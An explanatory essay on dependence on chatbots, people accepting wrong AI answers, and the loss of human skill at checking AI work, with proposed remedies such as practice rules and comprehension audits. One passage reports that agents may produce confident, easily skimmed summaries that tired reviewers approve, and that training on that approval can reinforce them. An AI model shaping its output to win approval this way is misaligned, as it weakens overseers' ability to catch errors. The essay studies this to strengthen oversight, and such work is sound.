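In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter of them (74) agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots, but this group's scores on existing questionnaires did not indicate dependence.

The participants' written accounts suggest why. They associated dependence with constant use, wanting to save time, and handing tasks over. They also described their own abilities weakening and feeling inadequate as a result. Some existing questionnaires measure something else. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, one of those the researchers drew on, measures preoccupation with the chatbot, loss of control, and harm to daily life. A person who can no longer face writing an email alone might score low on such a scale because she has never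 tried to stop.

People who felt dependent used chatbots more often than other participants did. They also agreed more strongly that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, so some may have hoped for enhancement and felt they got the opposite. But the researchers didn't test those abilities. Someone who watches a chatbot write a good paragraph in five seconds may feel that her own writing has got worse when it only looks worse by comparison. The researchers also recruited some participants through a newsletter for interns at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, so the sample can't show how many young adults feel dependent.

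Surveys in other countries have also found high rates. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a term later. About a quarter of the original 5,057 participants did not take the second survey, which could have affected the rise. Another study found addictive patterns of use in 33% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe. These percentages are not comparable with each other or with the 9% for stimulants, because the researchers used different questions and cut-offs.

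Studies of dependence on chatbots may not all have measured the same thing. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often use "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Some of the studies were about compulsive use, some about handing over mental work, and some about emotional attachment to a chatbot. Most surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely and depressed or whether lonely and depressed people use chatbots more.

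### Whether heavy use is addiction

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They say that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress, and difficulty functioning in daily life, which studies of chatbots have not provided. At least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction already existed, all adapted from the criteria for drug disorders. Such questionnaires could count ordinary enthusiasm as a symptom, for example when a programmer uses AI all day and thinks about it in the evening because she is interested in her job.

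In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze 334 Reddit posts and comments. The users described symptoms seen in other addictions, such as conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop. The researchers sort the cases into three types: people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a chatbot as a companion, and people who endlessly ask it questions. They attribute the appeal to what they call the "AI Genie", a chatbot's ability to give users exactly what they want with almost no effort.

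These accounts are good evidence that some people want to stop but have trouble doing so. They can't show how many, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction and so found people who already saw their use that way. Nobody examined the people who wrote the posts, some of whom may have had depression or another condition that explained their behaviour. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, warn against looking for a single cause, since genes and surroundings both contribute to mental illness.

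Two of the three types also have little to do with help in thinking. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT and spent about two hours a day with them, which affected his sleep and work. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and dropped the romantic themes, and gradually improved over the next ten days. He got better without giving up the chatbot, so the romance seems to have been the problem.

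Distress at losing something is weak evidence of dependence unless it is greater than the loss would explain. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed the app's erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger. Vasiliu compares this reaction to withdrawal, but people also grieve when they lose a friend or a home, without being considered addicted.

Both main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis list gambling disorder, and one also lists gaming disorder, but neither lists a disorder of chatbot use. Vasiliu prefers the term "problematic use", which may range from mild to severe, and that seems right for now. "Addiction" may prove the right word for a small group who keep trying to stop and failing, and whose lives are really harmed as a result. Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs that many people use without becoming addicted but that ruin the lives of others.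 If the comparison holds, the average user's experience is a poor guide to the risk for the most vulnerable users.

More research would help, but Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found that only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that commercial incentives are part of the reason, since AI companies want people to keep using their products.

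Whether heavy reliance on a chatbot is called addiction affects what kind of help people get. Someone who has tried for months to stop talking to a chatbot at night may need treatment. A student who can't write an essay without one may have no trouble putting it away, and she needs practice writing essays. If doctors diagnosed both of them as addicts, the student might learn to use the chatbot less and still be unable to write an essay.

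## Whether people catch wrong answers from AI

A person who relies on a chatbot may never find out that it gave her a wrong answer unless she checks. An outage is also a problem for her, but she knows when the service is down.

Psychologists were already writing about this problem in the 1990s. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, against available evidence. For example, a doctor using software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy might remove a harmless patch of tissue because the software marked it, or pass over a visible growth because the software didn't mark it.

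*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. Automation bias leads people into errors, but cognitive surrender can also happen when the answer is right, as when a student copies a correct solution without reading the question.

People may accept a wrong answer because they don't check it or because they can't. An accountant in a hurry might approve a report with a wrong tax rate that she would have noticed if she had looked. A tourist who doesn't know Japanese couldn't find the error in a chatbot's Japanese translation, however long he looked. A reminder or a reward might help the accountant, but the tourist would need to learn Japanese or ask someone who knows it. Using AI may also make people less able to check its answers, since programmers who learned a new library with AI were weakest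 at debugging.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people in three experiments, using short puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Almost any adult can do the sums needed to check the answer.

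In the first experiment, 359 people each did seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone. The others had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It explained each answer briefly and confidently, whether right or wrong.

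People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Shaw and Nave round these differences to a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15.

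The 80% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. The loss in accuracy covers all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chatbot. If it made no difference to those, the whole loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which people did open it:

Loss per puzzle on which people opened the chatbot = 14.3 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 27 points

So for every 100 wrong answers that people looked at, they accepted about 80, but they would have got the puzzle right without the chatbot in only about 27 of those cases. In the other 53 they would probably have got it wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer. Someone who works out 10 cents herself and then sees the chatbot give the same answer hasn't surrendered her judgement, because she did check the answer but made the same mistake.

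The third experiment helps to show whether people who miss wrong answers are unable to catch them or just don't check. The researchers paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the wrong answers they looked at, compared with 20% in a group without pay or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. A small payment can't give people an ability they lack, so the extra rejections suggest that many people could have checked but hadn't bothered.

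The wrong answers that people still accepted are harder to interpret. Some people may not have cared about 20 cents, while others may have checked and found nothing wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, which may have taught people that this chatbot was unreliable. Having less time also made people less likely to correct wrong answers. In the second experiment, people with only 30 seconds per puzzle corrected about 6% of the wrong answers they looked at, compared with about 20% across all three experiments.

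Access to the chatbot made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, people rated each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Doubt often prompts people to look again, but these people felt little more of it when the chatbot was wrong.

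### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who don't know a fact may have nothing to check an AI's answer against, but they can still say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested whether people do so when AI offers them an answer. The experiments asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some of them had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions the model was likely to get wrong, and it answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

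Among people who earned nothing for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those not paid for accuracy, the average rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

In the last three experiments, the researchers paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the results as shares of all questions.

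| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders about pay | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, with reminders about pay | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
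| AI shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI lowered people's scores, so some of them must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have guessed. If they had used it only where they had no idea, their scores couldn't have fallen, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

Paying people made them ask for advice less often and answer more accurately. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold an answer, not their ability to. That seems right for some people, but the payments were small and most of the effect remained. Even when reminded about pay before every question, people with AI said "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

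The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong so that sensible reliance on a good tool couldn't explain the results. But the participants didn't know that this AI was bad at film questions, and anyone whose own chatbot usually gets such questions right had some reason to believe it. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The paid participants with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they got 17% right and 81% wrong, and lost an average of about 6 cents a question.

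The participants were wrong about the AI as much as about films. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. If people do, it will harm them much less.

### Checking at work

At work, mistakes have consequences and people often know the subject. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. One nurse, for example, checked a leaflet ChatGPT had written for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

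People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, went with a change of −0.69 in the logarithm of the odds:

Change in the odds = e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

The odds that a person thought critically about a task halved with each extra point of trust in the AI. If she had an even chance of thinking critically about one task, the chance would be about one in three for a similar task on which she trusted the AI one point more. Each extra point of confidence in her own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%.

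Lee and colleagues sort people's reasons for not thinking critically into awareness, motivation and ability. People who lack awareness or motivation fail to check the AI's answers. One sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little room to think about the result. Someone who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns left verification to another part of the team. Ability was a barrier for the 58 people who described difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know enough about the subject.

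The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking, which may be too favorable. It also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to check less. Some may be confident because they checked similar answers in the past and found them correct. Checking a simple grammar correction is probably not worth the time.

To know when to check an AI's answers, people need some idea of how well they and the AI are doing. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they solved 13 but thought they had solved between 16 and 17. They also thought ChatGPT would have solved about 18 by itself, when it averaged below 14. Much of their overconfidence may therefore have come from overrating ChatGPT.

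The second study gives a reason to doubt that AI makes people overestimate themselves. This time the researchers included a group without AI and offered everyone a reward for judging their own score accurately. People with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and guessed they had solved 17.1, while people without it solved 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by about four problems, so AI raised scores without making people's estimates more accurate.

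The confidence ratings for individual answers are more worrying. In the first study, people's confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. That difference is too small to help them much in deciding which answers to check. People with more technical knowledge of AI judged their own scores slightly less accurately.

### Behaviour on the day and lasting judgement

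The experiments with puzzles, films and logic problems measured what people did while AI was available. They didn't test whether people who accepted wrong answers became worse at judging answers later. People improved quickly with pay and feedback, which suggests that many still had the ability and weren't using it.

Two other studies test more directly whether judgement suffers, and their results differ. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would answer correctly on a final test. People who had worked without AI beat their predictions by an average of 0.93 questions, and people who had worked with a plain AI assistant beat theirs by 0.53. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

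*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that their use of AI rose while their confidence in verifying its answers fell. The gap between their perceived and actual performance also widened, particularly on complex problems. This could be an early sign of lost judgement. But people can lose confidence in their checking without getting worse at it, and those who have learned how plausible a wrong answer can look should be less sure of catching one.

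### How often the AI has to be right

Even people who follow most wrong answers can be better off with AI, if it is right often enough. Let *p* be the share of answers that the AI gets right. With the rounded figures from the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot improves accuracy on average when:

25*p* > 15(1 − *p*)

*p* > 15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 37.5%

The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, which was above this level, and gave deliberately misleading answers the other half. People with access to it still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people working alone.

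The 37.5% figure assumes that the gain and the loss are fixed, though people might consult and trust an AI more as it improves. It also applies to people who solve fewer than half of the problems alone. An expert who would solve 95% alone needs a much more accurate AI, because right answers help her little and wrong ones could hurt her a lot. Finally, the calculation counts all mistakes equally. If the AI's errors fell on questions where a mistake does five times as much damage, it would have to be right more than 75 ÷ (25 + 75) = 75% of the time.

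### What an imperfect reviewer adds

When an AI is usually right, an organisation may let it do the work and have a person approve the result. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer behaves like people in the first puzzle experiment, rejecting 7% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the AI | 950 | 50 |
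| Rejected by the reviewer | about 67 | 10 |
| Approved by the reviewer | about 883 | 40 |

The reviewer rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, but nearly seven out of eight rejected answers are right because right answers are so much more common.

Whether this reviewer helps depends on what happens after she rejects an answer. If each question has only one right answer and she replaces the answers she rejects with her own, she turns 67 right answers into wrong ones and corrects at most 10. Her review then lowers accuracy from 95% to about 89%.

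If a rejection leads to a further check instead, the reviewer can be useful. Suppose a specialist checks all 77 rejected answers and always gets them right. The specialist keeps the 67 right answers and eliminates the 10 wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 96%. That takes about eight checks for every error found. Picking 77 answers at random would have turned up only about four errors, so the reviewer is better than chance at finding errors, though still weak. Using her is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than eight specialist checks and her own time.

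The specialist doesn't have to be perfect. If *q* is the share of rejected answers that the specialist gets right, whether the AI was right or wrong, then the process reduces errors when:

10*q* > 67(1 − *q*)

*q* > 67 ÷ 77 ≈ 87%

People may not reject the same percentages of right and wrong answers from an AI that is wrong one time in 20 as from one that is wrong half the time, though all of this assumes they would. A reviewer who has just read 50 good answers has little reason to look hard at the next one, and in the survey by Lee and colleagues, some people trusted AI with a task because it had handled similar ones well before. If she came to reject only 1% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, she would waste less of the specialist's time but catch only two or three errors out of 50. The errors might also be harder to see, since a better AI may no longer make the obvious ones.

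If her rates improved to match those of the group that received pay and feedback, she would catch about 21 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 74 right answers. But reviewers outside a laboratory seldom learn immediately whether they were correct.

### Deferring to a more accurate system

These numbers seem to justify a reviewer in accepting every answer. If an AI is right 95% of the time and she can't tell which answers are wrong, she will be right most often by accepting them all. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis for much the same reason. In both studies by Fernandes and colleagues, people working with ChatGPT scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT did alone, so their average would have been slightly higher if they had copied every answer.

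Shaw and Nave accept this argument, saying that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best choice when a system is statistically superior. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about their research, also says that deference may be rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

The argument is hard to fault for one person who has to choose one answer, if she knows the AI is more accurate on this kind of question, but that can be difficult to know. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their film questions on three more advanced models, which often got most of them right. But all three failed a question about what kind of vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and a user would have had no obvious reason to trust them less on that question than on the others.

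The argument also leaves out the value of a check whose errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose a reviewer works out each of the 1,000 answers herself before she sees the AI's, and she is right only 80% of the time. She would be a poor replacement for an AI that is right 95% of the time. But if her mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's, she will be right about 80% of the 50 questions that the AI gets wrong:

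Errors she exposes = 0.80 × 50 = 40

Right answers she disputes = 0.20 × 950 = 190

If a specialist settles all 230 disagreements correctly, at most 10 errors remain, compared with 40 when the reviewer only approved or rejected. The specialist makes about six checks for each error found, instead of eight. A person can therefore improve the work of a system much more accurate than she is, as long as she makes different mistakes. If she defers to the AI, she repeats its mistakes, and her agreement adds no information.

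Independence is hard to achieve. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments gave the wrong answers that people tend to reach by themselves, so even people who thought for themselves often agreed with it. Language models learn from human writing and may share some common human misconceptions. The film experiments suggest that seeing the AI's answer first also makes independent thought less likely. In Dolan's news article *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw advises people who want to protect their skills to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it.

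Checking every answer this way would use up most of the time that AI saves, so it makes sense mainly for a sample of the work or for decisions where an error would be serious. It also requires reviewers who can still do the work without AI, and they may lose that ability if AI does nearly all of it.

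## Keeping people able to check AI work

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, when they had computers run chemical plants and aircraft but kept people on hand to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement can leave those people unprepared when they are needed.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has three premises:

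- Automation takes over the routine work, so operators stop practising it.
- Operators need practice to keep their skill.
- Operators still have to handle whatever the automation can't, including the hardest cases.

If all three are true, whoever takes over in an emergency will be out of practice at the job.

Bainbridge thought that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Otherwise, the operator mostly watches the automated system. An experienced operator who runs a plant by hand can change its output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also forget what they know, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that readers passed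 an exam in and have not thought about since.

An emergency also takes more skill than an ordinary day, because the usual actions may not work. An operator who has only been watching knows less about the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Telling operators to watch more carefully does not help much. Even well-motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

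The problem was hard to see in the first automated plants because their operators had learned the job by hand, which later generations would not have done. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. She tells the story to show how much skill matters to workers, but these operators were also getting the practice that automation had taken away.

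### The argument applied to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar case, summed up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using a coding agent gives it a task and then approves its steps. The agent produces plans and code faster than she can read them, and after approving many harmless steps she may stop reading closely. Some experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

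Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts her approval as a success, training may produce more such summaries, and the next reviewer will find it even harder to stay alert.

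The evidence supports some of Bainbridge's three premises better than others. The first, that automation removes practice, is easy to accept for programming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

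The second premise, that skill needs practice, is well supported for pilots and plausible for the Finnish accountants, while the colonoscopy findings remain in dispute. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review which found that unused skills fade faster for tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than for physical ones. But handing over part of a task doesn't always weaken a person's skill at the rest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving. These results may not apply to chatbots, because a student with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do but can leave that decision to a chatbot.

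Whether the third premise holds depends on the job. A pilot has to fly the plane if the autopilot fails in the air, but lawyers can often wait until the next day if an AI service that drafts contracts fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process that engineers can stop simply and cheaply.

The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite does not fully support their slogan. Much of it shows that people accept wrong answers while AI is helping them, which could be due to inattention or habit. Those findings do not show that overseeing AI for months makes people unable to recognise a wrong answer.

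### Why a better check can leave people less able

An employer may let a skill fade even if she foresees it. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, modelled this choice for an organisation's verification capacity, its ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. In the model, people and an automated checker look for the same errors, and the checker sometimes stops working. The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for.

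The model puts all the evidence about a possible error on one scale, where the contributions add up:

Total evidence *E* = 0.25 + human skill + checker

The 0.25 is what people can see without special training. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, and then:

Share of errors detected = Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*, and 1.645 is the point with 5% of the curve above it. Extra evidence adds little once the organisation detects nearly everything. Suppose its people have a skill of 0.48. With a weak checker worth 2.25, one more unit of skill raises detection from about 53% to 64%. With a strong checker worth 16, it raises detection only from 99.3% to 99.5%. The training costs the same either way, so the organisation with the strong checker has less reason to buy it.

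The table gives Gan and Gan's illustration for three organisations whose checkers have been working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Detected while checker works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle (6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
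| Best (16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives its staff no routine practice. When the checker first fails, they detect only slightly more errors than people with no special training, who would detect about 13%. The staff start to rebuild their skill at once, and after ten periods they are only about 6 points behind the staff who had the weakest checker.

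The managers in this example foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every error they miss. Over a long run that includes periods when the checker is down, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during those periods, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An air traffic control centre should not accept that trade-off, though a billing department might be happy to.

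Managers who bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. If the organisation with the middle checker bore 30% of the harm from its errors, it would detect 23% of them instead of 50% when the checker first failed.

A manager might plan to retrain people after a failure, but training takes time. Gan and Gan work through a case in which the organisation needs a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to count. If the organisation starts with exactly 1, its skill over the four periods is:

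1 → 0.90 → 0.81 → 0.729

It meets its requirement in the first period and falls short in the next three. To have enough in the fourth period, after three losses, it needs a starting stock *S* such that:

*S* × 0.9³ = 1

*S* = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.37

Before anything goes wrong, the organisation therefore has to keep about 37% more skill than it needs. If training took eight periods to take effect, it would have to keep 1 ÷ 0.9⁷ ≈ 2.09 times what it needs. It could keep less if some people were already in training, or if working without the checker kept everyone in practice.

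All these figures come from a model, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. Gan and Gan chose illustrative values for the strength of the checkers and the rate of loss, and a "period" has no fixed length. Their result also holds only if a better checker makes human skill less useful. Some tools make skill more useful. A new kind of scan, for example, is valuable only to a specialist who can read it, so an organisation that bought one would have reason to train more people.

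To test the idea, Gan and Gan propose giving teams a checking tool in random order and repeatedly testing people without it. The study would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures skill with a standard error of about 0.8, while the loss in a single period of their illustration is only 0.37.

### Practice rules and planted errors

In some industries, regulators set a minimum amount of practice instead of leaving it to employers. To fly a type of aircraft for a US airline, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. *Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator at a US nuclear power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working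 independently again. According to Gan and Gan, reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary.

Rules like these guarantee some practice, though not always the right kind. A pilot could make three landings in 90 days while always relying on the flight computer to navigate, and the pilots in Casner's simulator had more trouble with mental tasks like navigation than with handling the aircraft. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying, but three years later government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did it. The reactor rules seem better designed, because the simulator can give operators the emergency practice they get little of on a quiet shift.

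Bainbridge had similarly suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the most spending on training. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the best checker has the least incentive to spend money on training.

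Gan and Gan suggest that reviewers of AI work could follow rules modelled on those for reactor operators. Each reviewer would do a minimum amount of checking and take regular tests, both without AI, and anyone who fell below the minimum would return to reviewing under supervision. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

Both papers recommend planting known errors in the work to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers who learned their results immediately would get the kind of feedback that, together with pay, helped people reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. But this method only tests whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues add that recording how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results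 against them in performance reviews.

An organisation that has let its checking skill decline can still protect itself for a while by flagging more work as suspect. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff who have just lost the best checker detect 21.5% of errors if they accept false alarms on 5% of sound work. They detect 50.6% if they accept false alarms on 20%, but they then hold up four times as much sound work.

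### Audits of what researchers understand

Rules requiring regular practice suit jobs like flying, where the task stays much the same for years. AI research changes quickly, and one person may direct hundreds of agents. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. In these cases, Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result, possibly without understanding it.

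Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that use AI to build AI. Independent auditors with access to the company's systems would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it before telling the researchers responsible. They would question the researchers soon afterwards, so that nobody had time to cram. The session would last up to about ninety minutes and resemble a doctoral student's thesis examination. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one researcher would have to show that they had understood it when they approved it.

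If a team failed, the company would have to pause releasing any system that depended on the work until the team had corrected the failure. A unit that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything.

The auditors would not have to examine everything. If a share *f* of all work would fail, and they choose *n* pieces at random, then:

Chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

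Auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. They could quickly discover that a company had lost track of much of its own research, but they could easily miss one badly understood experiment.

The scheme is only a proposal, and the evidence that companies need it is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. This might be because reviewers are paying less attention, or because automatic tools are removing simple mistakes before a person looks. A researcher could also understand an experiment well enough to explain its design perfectly and still overlook a sign error in the code. Planted errors would test more directly whether people catch mistakes, so the two methods would work better together.

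### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use in hiring. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

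Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if an automated check failed. A company could meet the requirement on the first day by appointing an experienced recruiter to oversee its hiring software, but over the next five years she might assess hardly any applications herself.

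An overseer also needs more than competence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she can do anything effective about them. More practice improves only her ability to identify them. If she can't see the applications that the software rejected, she can't tell which ones it rejected by mistake, however skilled she is. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving her the power to prevent it.

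### When a machine can do the checking

Practice and audits take time and money, and they are worth it only if people have to do the checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways automating AI research could make it easier to oversee. AI systems leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code may have more time for review. But companies might employ fewer researchers, who would know less about the details and have more to check. Chan and colleagues treat the overall effect as an open question and propose ways to measure it.

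Mathematics provides the best case for letting machines take over. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

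Nobody had to. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the proof met four criteria:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
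- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes checks he ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Claude had helped both to find the proof and to check it, but its opinion of the proof did not affect the result, because the checkers follow fixed rules. Other people also ran their own checks.

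Bainbridge's argument has little force for proof checkers. A proof checker does not get bored, so it can check the last line of a proof as strictly as the first. If it broke, mathematicians could wait for a repair, so they don't need to stay in practice at reading enormous proofs.

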